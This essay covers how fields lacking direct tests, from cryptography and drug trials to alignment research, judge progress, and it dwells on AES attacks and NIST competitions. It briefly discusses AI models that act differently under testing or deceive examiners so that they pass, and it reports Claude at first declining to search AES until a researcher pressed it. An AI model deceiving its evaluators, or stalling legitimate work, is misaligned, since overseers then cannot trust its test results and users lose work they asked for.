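# How fields without ground truth judge their own progress

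## What does it mean for a field to lack ground truth?

Ground truth is a direct and trusted check of whether people have achieved their aim. The phrase comes from remote sensing, where an analyst labels a patch of a satellite image as maple forest and someone then visits the spot to check the trees. After enough visits, the analyst can estimate how often the labels are wrong, and so knows roughly how far to trust them on patches nobody has visited. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely, for whatever labels they train on, including the opinions of human raters. A rater's opinion is not ground truth in the strict sense, because nobody has directly checked whether it is right.

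Some fields have no ground truth to check their work against. Cryptographers want ciphers that nobody will ever break, aviation regulators want control systems that almost never fail, and philosophers want answers to questions where they cannot agree on what an answer would look like. People in these fields still have to decide which cipher to standardize, which aircraft may carry passengers and whose research to fund. They use proxies to help them decide. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what nobody can measure, such as how many years a cipher has withstood attack, or how much a tumor has shrunk when the real concern is how long the patient will live.

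Sometimes an outcome later shows whether a judgment was right. For example, somebody breaks a cipher that was judged secure, or patients who took a drug turn out to live no longer than those who didn't. Such a later verdict comes too late to inform the original decision, but it can show whether the proxy behind that decision was any good.

Some proxies match the goal more closely than others. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), a paper on training AI models, gives an example in which the two match exactly. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and success is judged by a sound proof checker (a program that never accepts an invalid proof), then any attempt that passes the test has achieved the goal. In other cases, an attempt can do well on the proxy and badly on the goal, and it is hard to know how often that happens.

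### True, safe and improving

People who ask whether a field is making progress may be asking whether its claims are true, whether the systems it builds are safe, or whether the field is getting better at its work. Good evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering the others.

The truth of a claim is often the easiest thing to settle about it. If a cryptographer claims that an attack recovers a key in an hour, a colleague can run the attack and time it. If a laboratory reports that an AI model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests, another laboratory can repeat the requests. But the model may still be dangerous even if the report is accurate, because the report doesn't cover how the model responds to other harmful requests.

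To call a system safe is to claim that something will not happen, usually with no end date. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a computer system is insecure but not that it is secure, since a system with no known flaw may have one that nobody has found. Herley mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those fifteen years do not show that the password is strong, nor do they refute somebody who insists that a thief will guess it one day. The claim that nobody will guess it within ten years could be settled by waiting ten years, though only for that password and those years.

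Judging whether a field is improving means comparing it with its own past, which requires a measure that stays the same over time. A field can accumulate true findings without getting closer to its goal. Defenders can build each system better than the last and still fall behind if attackers improve faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe a field that had the means to measure its own improvement but did not use them. Engineers had spent two decades refining formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program has some property, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. The tools had visibly improved, but whether the resulting systems were any more reliable was a matter of opinion.

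A field can correct its mistakes more easily when its hypotheses are easy to test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light traveled. Belief in it was widespread but poorly supported, and it lasted until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged it. Physicists could correct this mistake because they could test it by measurement. Bowkis and colleagues add that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify, and that a field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

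Without that sort of correction, researchers tend to rely on each other's approval. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, an essay about research on the safety of AI systems, complains that by default, a project in this field gets only one piece of feedback, which is how well people receive the published paper. Reception is also a proxy, and a poor one if the readers share the author's mistakes.

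### Why a direct test can be missing

In cryptography and security engineering, a system that has never been broken may still be insecure, because the attacker who could break it may not have tried yet. *Security in the Real World* observes that a thousand random people testing a product for a month can report whether it works but not whether its security is broken. Schneier points out in *Schneier's Law* that anyone, expert or amateur, can design a cipher that he himself cannot break, so only long analysis by the best cryptographers counts for much as evidence of security. Engineers can also confirm that a system meets a list of security goals, but Herley objects that it can meet them all and still fail, because an attacker is free to try something outside the list.

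Aviation has no such opponent (sabotage aside), but the failures at issue are too rare to wait for. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a flight-control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce a single failure. The service record is still more informative than it is in security, because bad weather does not adapt to exploit an aircraft's weaknesses. A million flying hours without a failure are therefore some evidence about the next thousand, provided that the design and its use stay the same.

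Drug developers want patients to live longer or feel better, and they can observe whether this happens. Doing so takes years and large, expensive trials, so they often first measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, in place of survival or well-being. They can still observe the outcome eventually if somebody keeps following the patients. Development also moves from the test tube to animals to people, and each stage tests the predictions developers made at the previous one.

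Mathematicians have an excellent test for finished proofs but none for work in progress. They can check a proof line by line, and a computer can check it too if it is written in a suitable formal language. But nobody can measure how far the field is from a proof it does not have. A problem that has been open for a century may be solved next year or never, and calling it 60 percent solved has no precise meaning.

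Drug development and mathematics only partly lack ground truth, because it becomes available later. It is missing when a company must choose which drug to carry forward or a mathematician must choose where to spend ten years.

Philosophy is worse off because philosophers disagree both about the answers and about what would show an answer to be right. We can count how many philosophers hold a given view and track that number over decades, but the number isn't a proxy for any agreed fact. A critic who distrusts the majority can accept the count and still deny that it measures progress.

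| Field | What people want | What prevents a direct test | What stands in for the test | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | A cipher that nobody can break | The attack that works may be one that nobody has tried | Years of failed attacks by experts; proofs that rest on unproved assumptions | Only bad news: a break shows weakness, and nothing shows lasting strength |
| Security engineering | Systems that keep intruders out | Attackers adapt, and may step outside the designers' list of threats | Design goals met; flaws that testers find | Only bad news: a breach, if anybody notices it |
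| Aviation | Catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours | Such failures are too rare to observe in testing | Analysis, strict development rules, near misses | Accidents and accumulated flying hours, both of them slow to arrive |
| Drug development | Longer or better lives | The outcome takes years and large trials | Surrogate endpoints such as tumor size | Yes: survival and well-being in long trials and follow-up |
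| Mathematics | A proof of an open problem | Nobody can measure the distance to a proof | Partial results; expert opinion | Yes: a proof or a refutation that others can check, at no predictable date |
| Philosophy | A right answer, or a better understanding | Philosophers do not agree on a criterion of success | Agreement among philosophers; the quality of arguments | None that all sides accept |

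### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Its worst failures could be catastrophic and irreversible, and Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that nobody could ethically "test to failure" at that scale. Future systems will also differ from the ones available for study. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can for now test their solutions reliably only on models weaker than humans, and that those solutions may stop working on stronger ones. A system may also behave differently when somebody is testing it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose doping investigators established only years after the last of his seven Tour de France wins. If a developer changes the training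 and then sees fewer deceptive answers, the model may have become more honest or better at not getting caught. Some ground truth is still available, since a person can read a transcript of a weaker system's behavior and judge it directly. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, ground truth disappears when the system is smarter than its overseer. Researchers therefore work with proxies, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its own evaluations are only proxies for how a model will misbehave in real use.

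### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a design has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, and a test catches 90 percent of unsafe designs and never rejects a safe one. If 100 out of 200 such designs are unsafe, the test rejects 90 of them and passes the other 10, along with all 100 safe designs. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a design is unsafe from 50 percent to 10 in 110, or about 9 percent.

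Nearly all of that reassurance depends on the 90 percent catch rate. If *c* is the share of unsafe designs that the test catches, the chance that a passing design is unsafe is (1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*). With a catch rate of 99 percent, this is 1 in 101. With 50 percent it is 1 in 3, and with zero it stays at 1 in 2, because everything passes. If the developers think it equally likely that the test catches 90 percent of unsafe designs or none, then on average 55 of the 100 unsafe designs pass, and a passing design has a 55 in 155 chance of being unsafe, or about 35 percent. Even if the test is excellent, a pass gives little reassurance when nobody knows that it is.

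A second test with the same 90 percent catch rate would reduce the risk from 1 in 11 to 1 in 101, but only if it misses different designs from the first. If both tests miss the same ten designs, the second adds nothing. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this in alignment research, where ten papers that each suggest a model is safe could look like overwhelming evidence even though all ten rely on one mistaken assumption.

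Navaie makes the more alarming suggestion that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. That cannot be true in the example above, where safe designs always pass. But suppose honest systems are sometimes clumsy and pass only 80 percent of the time, while deceptive ones detect what the examiner wants and always pass. If a system was equally likely to be honest or deceptive before the test, it is 56 percent likely to be deceptive after passing. So a pass is evidence of deception only if deceptive systems pass more often than honest ones, which is a factual question about the particular test.

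Estimating a test's catch rate requires running it on cases whose outcome is already known from another source. If 50 designs later proved unsafe and the test had flagged 45 of them beforehand, its estimated catch rate is 90 percent. Bernstein, in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, does something similar for ciphers, comparing the candidates that a standards body selected with the ones that cryptographers have since broken. Such a comparison is never finished when later evidence can show that a cipher is broken but not that it is secure. Each new break adds to the count of misses, and the ciphers that remain unbroken may or may not be secure.

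Bowkis and colleagues mention another route, which is to understand the link between the proxy and the goal well enough to predict the result without observing it. This would be valuable, but people would still want to know how often the theory's earlier predictions had come true, and whether those cases resembled the new one. In alignment research, developers who wrongly approve a system might learn of their mistake through a disaster. People have reason to trust a proxy when it has predicted later verdicts, and a field that gets few verdicts, or cannot survive the bad ones, has to test its proxies on smaller, older or safer cases than the one it cares about.

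## How does a record of failed attacks show that a cipher is strong?

Cryptographers judge a cipher mainly by how long it has withstood attempts to break it. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. The rest of the cipher is a fixed procedure that outsiders may know. The best-known example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001. One version, AES-128, uses a 128-bit key.

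An attacker can always try every key until one produces readable text. Designers choose keys long enough to make this exhaustive key search impractical. AES-128 has 2^128 possible keys. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about eleven billion years to try them all.

A cipher's security level is the estimated work of the best known attack, measured in bits, where *n* bits means about 2^*n* operations. A break is any attack that takes less work than the designers claimed an attack would need, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack on AES-128 that needed 2^120 operations would count as a break, although it would take the billion machines 42 million years.

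By this definition AES-128 is already broken. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published the biclique attack on the full cipher. Nasr and Carlini write in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that such attacks beat exhaustive search by only about two bits, which would cut the eleven billion years to a little under three billion. The biclique attack still goes through every key and saves time only by sharing part of the computation among them, so cryptographers generally don't see it as a sign that the cipher is failing.

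### Why designers publish their ciphers

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Armies lose equipment, and clerks change sides. A user can replace a stolen key in a minute, but replacing a stolen design means replacing every machine that runs it.

Publication also lets strangers attack the design, and without such attacks its survival is weak evidence that it is strong. In 1994 the electronics company Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic, a transit and access card with a secret cipher. The cipher seemed secure for more than a decade because hardly anyone qualified to attack it had seen it. Then researchers worked out the design by examining the chip, and by 2008 they could recover keys in seconds.

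### Rounds and the security margin

AES-128 scrambles a 16-byte block of text by repeating nearly the same round ten times. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table called the S-box, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with part of the key. One round scrambles the text poorly, but each further round scrambles it more.

Cryptanalysts, the people who look for attacks, usually cannot break all the rounds of a serious cipher, so they remove rounds until they can break what remains. The cipher's security margin is the difference between its full number of rounds and the most rounds they have broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons for studying weakened versions. A technique that works on them may later extend to the full cipher, and the effort needed to break them helps people estimate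 how strong the full cipher is.

When Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted the design of AES in 1998, they knew of attacks on six rounds, and they added four more rounds as a margin. By 2000, others had attacked seven rounds. *A possible intrinsic weakness of AES and other cryptosystems* (2010) lists one attack from that year that takes 2^120 operations and requires nearly every possible block of text, encrypted under the same key. Since then, cryptanalysts have made seven-round attacks far more efficient, but nobody has published an attack on eight rounds of AES-128 that saves more than a few bits over exhaustive search.

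| Year of seven-round attack | Chosen plaintexts needed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2^128 − 2^119 | 2^120 |
| 2010 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2013 | 2^105 | 2^99 |
| 2026 | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

A chosen plaintext is a message that the attacker picks and gets the key's owner to encrypt. Cryptanalysts assume attackers have this power because a cipher that resists such attackers will also resist weaker ones.

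### The seven-round attack of July 2026

Derbez, Fouque and Jean published the 2013 attack in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. In July 2026 Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published a faster version that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Both attacks exploit a regularity in the middle of the cipher. When 256 messages that differ in only one byte pass through four rounds, one byte from each result gives a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 possible lists of that length, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, and later refinements shrank the number an attacker has to consider much further. The attacker stores these lists in a table beforehand. He then guesses the key bytes that govern the outer rounds, undoes those rounds, and looks up the resulting list. It will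 be in the table if the guess is right and almost certainly won't be if the guess is wrong.

In the 2013 attack, the attacker had to repeat the lookup for all 256 possible values of one of these key bytes. Claude avoided this by using the structure of the S-box, which inverts each byte in a 256-element number system and then applies a simpler transformation. This structure means the unknown byte alters the list in a predictable way, so the attacker can compute a fingerprint of the list that is the same whatever the byte is, and do one lookup instead of 256. The fingerprint takes extra work to compute, but Claude also found savings elsewhere, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one counts operations.

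The imaginary billion machines, each performing a trillion AES computations per second, would now need between nine and 38 days, compared with 20 years for the 2013 attack. But the attacker must first obtain 2^105 chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the overall complexity of the attack has not improved, because data remains the bottleneck. They also give a version that needs less data and more memory. Its largest requirement, among data, memory and computation, is 2^96.3, down from 2^99 for the comparable 2013 attack, a reduction by a factor of about 6.5.

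Nobody can run the full attack, so the speedup is partly inferred. Nasr and Carlini ran every step on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but only after using their knowledge of the key to skip the two steps that are too large to perform. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the result a modest improvement and doubts that anyone can yet say how much of the speedup is real.

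Nothing has changed for users of AES, and the margin is still three rounds out of ten. But the result shows that researchers can leave a useful idea untried for decades, even in a cipher as heavily studied as AES. One day after Anthropic's announcement, a cryptography archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also speeds up the 2013 attack by exploiting the inversion in the S-box. Bao, Guo and colleagues find it surprising that nobody had examined whether the inversion was useful for attacks of this kind. Daemen and Rijmen had published the S-box in 1998.

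### DES and the key that was too short

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, with 16 rounds and a 56-bit key. The US government adopted it in 1977. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that the key was too short, estimating that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

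Cleverer attacks on DES never became as useful as trying keys. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which follows how a chosen difference between two messages spreads through the cipher's rounds. Against the full DES it requires 2^47 chosen plaintexts, or about a petabyte of text encrypted under a single key. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis needs 2^43 known plaintexts, about 70 terabytes. Matsui carried it out in 1994 on twelve workstations in 50 days, but he generated the encrypted text himself, and a real attacker would have to get it from the victim.

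Two decades of analysis therefore gave a fairly accurate picture of the internal design of DES, which held up well against attack. The analysis could not make up for the key being too short, which anyone could calculate from the price of hardware. The government had this warning from the beginning but still reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. It began looking for a successor in 1997 and withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the public demonstration. Many banks had meanwhile switched to applying DES three times with different keys, which was slower but let them put off replacing it.

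### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and people digitally sign the fingerprint instead of the file. If an attacker can make a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other, so the attacker can get a harmless file signed and then substitute a harmful one. Someone who hashes files at random can expect a collision after about 2^(*n*/2) attempts for an *n*-bit fingerprint, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. MD5, which Ronald Rivest published in 1992, has 128-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision would take at most about 2^64 attempts. SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints, which raised that limit to about 2^80.

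In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the inner component of MD5, under conditions that a real attacker could not arrange, and recommended that people stop relying on MD5. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced real MD5 collisions in 2004. Some of the companies that vouch for websites' identities kept signing certificates with MD5, and in 2008 researchers used a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure site.

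The interval was longer for SHA-1. In February 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu announced an attack that needed 2^69 operations instead of 2^80, still too many to run in practice. In February 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding them took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one processor and 110 years on one graphics card. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had spent about $75,000 to produce a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each file begins.

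A theoretical break is valuable mainly because it gives people time to switch. Users of both functions had years of warning, but many used up most of that time before they did. The US standards agency NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. Certificate companies kept issuing SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, and Google's Chrome browser began rejecting them in January 2017, one month before the collision appeared.

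They also cannot count on getting it. SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, had no known serious weakness until an attack broke it in an hour on a laptop. SHA-1's margin was also little warning. Early in 2005 Vincent Rijmen and Elisabeth Oswald published an attack on 53 of its 80 rounds, which left a third of the rounds as a margin. Wang's group announced its attack on all 80 that February.

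### Are the margins too large?

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design the BLAKE hash functions, argued in *Too Much Crypto* (2019) that many ciphers and hash functions have more rounds than the evidence justifies. He proposed nine rounds instead of ten for AES-128, eight instead of 20 for the cipher ChaCha, and ten instead of 24 for the hash function SHA-3. Fewer rounds require less computation and energy, and ChaCha would run about two and a half times as fast.

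Aumasson argues that cryptanalysts tend to make most of their progress in the first years after a design appears, and that later papers mostly make attacks more efficient but still impossible to run. He also points out that safety margins are inconsistent, since attacks cover seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 but only about seven of the 20 rounds of ChaCha. If a 30 percent margin is enough for the world's most important cipher, it is hard to see why ChaCha needs 65 percent. Aumasson and his co-designers followed this advice in BLAKE3 (2020), which uses seven rounds, compared with ten in its predecessor, BLAKE2s.

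Defenders of the larger margins reply that using too few rounds would do far more harm than using too many. Unnecessary rounds add a little time to each message, and many processors run AES so fast that users would never notice if those rounds were removed. Too few rounds could force everyone to replace a cipher in a hurry, and the histories of DES and SHA-1 suggest that a replacement takes a decade or more. SHA-1 is also a counterexample to the idea that a margin of about a third is comfortable. Aumasson's side can answer that SHA-1 was designed before Wang's techniques were public, and that hash functions are more exposed than ciphers because the attacker knows every input.

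The 2026 result supports both sides. A new, tireless kind of attacker spent about $100,000 of computing on seven-round AES-128 without extending the attack to another round, as Aumasson would have predicted. But it also found an idea that specialists had missed, and security margins exist to cover such ideas. Since the extra rounds waste little and the loss from a break could be very large, the case for trimming AES-128 is weak. The case is stronger for ChaCha and SHA-3, where designers could remove several rounds and still leave a larger proportional margin than AES has.

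### From survival to strength

Suppose a cipher has a fatal flaw, and each year of research has a 20 percent chance of finding it. The flaw would go unnoticed for 25 years less than half a percent of the time, so a cipher that survives that long probably doesn't have such a flaw. If the yearly chance is only 2 percent, the flaw would go unnoticed 60 percent of the time, so 25 years of survival is weak evidence. The two cases differ in how much skilled effort went into looking for the flaw.

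That effort is rarely recorded, because cryptanalysts publish attacks that work and seldom list the ones that didn't. A reputation for strength may also discourage people from trying. Anthropic reports that early runs ended with Claude saying that AES was too well studied to offer anything easy, and that a researcher had to keep insisting before Claude searched in earnest. Human researchers who need results for their careers have the same reason to look elsewhere. If they do, people try less hard to break the cipher in later years than in earlier ones, and its survival in those later years is weaker evidence of strength.

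Researchers have also put far more effort into attacking some ciphers than others. In the same project, Claude found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. It recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^86 operations. Anthropic is still working out the details, but the attack is easier to trust than the AES result because it can be run. Full LEA and full AES both remain unbroken, but such a large improvement suggests that people had studied LEA much less thoroughly than AES. Green has a similar worry about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. He thinks too few people have worked on its underlying mathematical problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist.

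AI systems could make the effort easier to measure. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models each broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group. Such scores roughly indicate what share of flaws an attacker can find, although a high score on easy schemes reveals little about its ability to find flaws that experts have missed for 25 years.

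Companies can also report what failed. In December 2026 Meta published an AI-assisted study of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. According to IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado*, the AI models tried 17 strategies against the full cipher without success, but improved the known attacks on weakened versions. A second model, assigned to refute the findings, found four errors in the initial claims. Recording the 17 failures is more useful than reporting an unspecified number, because the next team can see which approaches nobody has tried.

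A public record of attacks leaves out results that attackers keep secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, revealed in 1994 that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974, about sixteen years before Biham and Shamir published it. The designers had strengthened DES against the technique and kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would do, and outsiders could not tell which of its interventions helped them. Secret knowledge has also helped attackers. In 2012 investigators found that Flame, an espionage program, carried a Microsoft signature forged with a form of MD5 collision attack that no academic had published.

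In December 2026, the NSA issued a new warning urging operators of sensitive networks to move to newer algorithms faster, after AI companies had privately told the US government about unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use. An official said that the discovery behind the warning was separate from the findings Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. Because the weaknesses were unpublished, outside cryptographers could not work out how many bits of security the affected systems had lost.

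## Do public competitions select stronger ciphers?

Standards bodies often choose ciphers by public competition. Teams submit designs, cryptographers from anywhere try to break them, and the organizer picks from those that remain unbroken. Rival teams in a well-known contest have a reason to attack each other's entries, whereas an unknown cipher published online can go years without a serious attack.

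Part of the case for competitions rests on Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006 without an open contest. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a back door into it, and a review committee then urged NIST to hold open competitions where appropriate. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) agrees that algorithms chosen without competitions have often failed, but he finds surprisingly little research on which selection procedures reduce the risk of failure.

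### From the call to the standard

A competition starts with a call for proposals stating what kind of algorithm the organizer wants and how strong it must be. Each team submits a full specification, working software and its own analysis of possible attacks. The organizer publishes every complete entry, and others try to break it. NIST posts all relevant comments on its current candidates in full. In one such comment, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, Le (2026) announced an attack that weakens eight of the 11 proposed versions of the SNOVA signature scheme.

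After a year or more, the organizer publishes a report and a shorter list of candidates, and the process repeats. Teams may repair their designs between rounds, so an attack does not necessarily eliminate a candidate. SNOVA, for example, advanced to the next round three months after Le's comment. After the final round, the organizer selects one or more designs and writes a standard.

NIST opened the AES contest in 1997, accepted 15 designs in 1998, cut them to five in 1999 and chose Daemen and Rijmen's design in 2000. Bernstein estimates from what happened to those 15 entries that a new cipher has about a one-in-three chance of being broken by a published attack within a year. NIST held a similar contest for hash functions after Wang's attacks on MD5 and SHA-1. It received 64 entries and in 2012 chose Keccak, which became SHA-3.

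The largest of these contests sought replacements for the public-key cryptography that now protects most internet traffic. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break that cryptography, though nobody has built one yet. NIST called for submissions in December 2016 and posted 69 complete ones a year later. It cut the field in 2019 and again in 2020, and in July 2022 it chose four designs to standardize and kept four others for a fourth round of study. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

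### How many of the 69 failed

In 2023 Bernstein checked which of the 69 submissions had failed. He counted one as broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, the minimum strength NIST had set. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2^143 gates, or elementary logic operations. Bernstein judged each design as first submitted, ignoring later repairs, and counted it as unbroken when it was unclear how much computation an attack required.

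| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

NIST's list for round two had 26 names, which Bernstein traced back to 28 of the original submissions. Some teams had merged their entries, and two had replaced theirs with new designs.

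Some of the designs failed badly. Ward Beullens and Simon Blackburn could forge a WalnutDSA signature in under a second, though the scheme was supposedly as strong as AES-128. Bernstein lists demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken designs. For the other 13 he relies on published estimates, which range from 2^35 to 2^121 operations, so a few of these "broken" designs are still far from practical to attack.

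A first round of public attack helped by removing 21 bad designs, but a quarter of the survivors failed within the next five years. Bernstein tested the optimistic hypothesis that at least 90 percent of the designs in each of three groups would be secure, and all three groups fell well short. He warns that the true failure rates could be much higher.

### Did NIST choose better than chance?

The 36 percent surprised Bernstein because NIST had called security its most important criterion. A random draw of 28 of the 48 surviving designs would have included seven of the 12 bad ones on average, but NIST picked ten. Bernstein calculates that a random draw would have less than one chance in 100 of doing so badly.

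That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It gives the chance that at least ten of the chosen designs fail and that no more than 12 fail in the whole group. Taking the 12 failures as given, a random draw would include ten or more of them about 4 percent of the time. Bernstein acknowledges that the failures were also not independent. Four of the ten used the same kind of error-correcting code and fell to the same attack, and two others were sister designs with a shared flaw. If each of these clusters counts as one design, six of the eight remaining failures were among NIST's choices, and a random draw would do at least that badly almost one time in five. The figures therefore give little evidence that NIST chose worse than chance, and none that it chose better.

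The chosen designs may also have failed more often because more people attacked them. Cryptanalysts had a reason to work on candidates that might become standards, and flaws in the other 20 may have gone unnoticed. If attacks in the following years had broken six more of those 20 and no more of the 28, the comparison would have slightly favored NIST. Bernstein takes this possibility seriously but notes that several of the dropped designs closely resembled chosen ones, so an attack on one often applied to the other.

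NIST also had aims besides picking the safest designs. In its slides about the selection, it mentioned wanting to "keep diversity", and a shortlist for further study can reasonably include unusual designs that carry more risk. None of the five designs that NIST had picked for standardization by 2025 is among Bernstein's 33. This is weaker evidence of good selection than it seems, because any organizer that rejects every design already known to be broken will have no known failures among its picks on the day it chooses.

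Bernstein was hardly neutral. He had helped design several of the submissions and had sued for NIST's records of the competition. But he published his data, so others can check each classification against the cited attack.

### Speed and scarce attackers

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favored fast designs, and that fast designs may tend to be weaker. Judges can measure speed quickly but have no way to measure security, so they can easily end up comparing unbroken designs mainly on speed. A designer can usually make a cipher faster by cutting its security margin, so judges who choose the fastest unbroken design will tend to choose one that was barely strong enough to survive. NIST published the qualities it had considered but no weights for them, so outsiders cannot tell how much speed counted.

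Speed sometimes improves security, because people may turn off encryption that is too slow. From 2015 Google required Android phones to encrypt their storage, but it exempted cheap phones on which AES was slow. It ended the exemption in 2019 with Adiantum, a scheme that decrypted 112 megabytes per second on one common processor, compared with 20 for AES. Bernstein accepts this example but thinks cryptographers often exaggerate the value of speed. He admits that he has the same incentive to exaggerate it, since much of his work is making software faster.

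He traces one exaggeration to a report by Akamai, a company that delivers web pages, which claimed that a delay of 100 milliseconds could cut online sales by up to 7 percent. A 2020 study of post-quantum signatures cited the report to support its premise that a few hundred extra milliseconds to set up a connection would be unacceptable. But in Akamai's data for desktop computers, pages that loaded in 1.1 seconds led to a sale about 6 percent of the time, and pages that loaded in 1.8 seconds about 12 percent of the time. Different kinds of pages load at different speeds, which could explain the whole pattern, so the data are not evidence that slowing pages down increases sales.

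Even a contest that picks a mathematically sound cipher can overlook other dangers. When software looks up AES's S-box values in a table, the lookup time can depend on secret data, and an attacker who measures it can learn about the key. The evaluators of AES believed these lookups were safe, a mistake that Bernstein says still causes security problems. In the SHA-3 contest, NIST required that finding a file to match a given 512-bit fingerprint take 2^512 attempts, a level of security he considers useless. Meeting this requirement made SHA-3 slower, which gave people a reason to keep using older, weaker hash functions.

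A contest also divides a small number of skilled attackers among many designs, so time spent breaking a hopeless entry is lost to the serious ones. Bernstein would like researchers to measure how much work competitions create and how much effort each candidate receives. The rules can also misdirect that effort. NIST's contest was meant to find designs that resist quantum computers, yet none of the breaks Bernstein counted came from a quantum attack. For most candidates, the known attacks using ordinary computers were closer to NIST's threshold than the quantum ones. Anyone hoping to announce a break therefore had reason to work on non-quantum attacks, and quantum attacks may have received less study.

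### Rainbow and SIKE

In February 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005 that NIST had chosen as one of seven finalists. His attack recovered a key in 53 hours on a laptop.

SIKE failed even more abruptly. This encryption scheme used isogenies, which are maps between the elliptic curves used in older public-key cryptography. Two people start from the same public curve, and each follows a secret map to a new curve and publishes the result. To get a shared secret, they must also publish where their maps send certain points. Some specialists had already worried about these points, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used them to break unusual variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself.

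On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovers the secret map from the extra points, using a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attack first took about an hour on a single processor core, and they soon cut this to ten minutes. Within a year, Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler could recover a key for one of SIKE's larger versions in 11 seconds.

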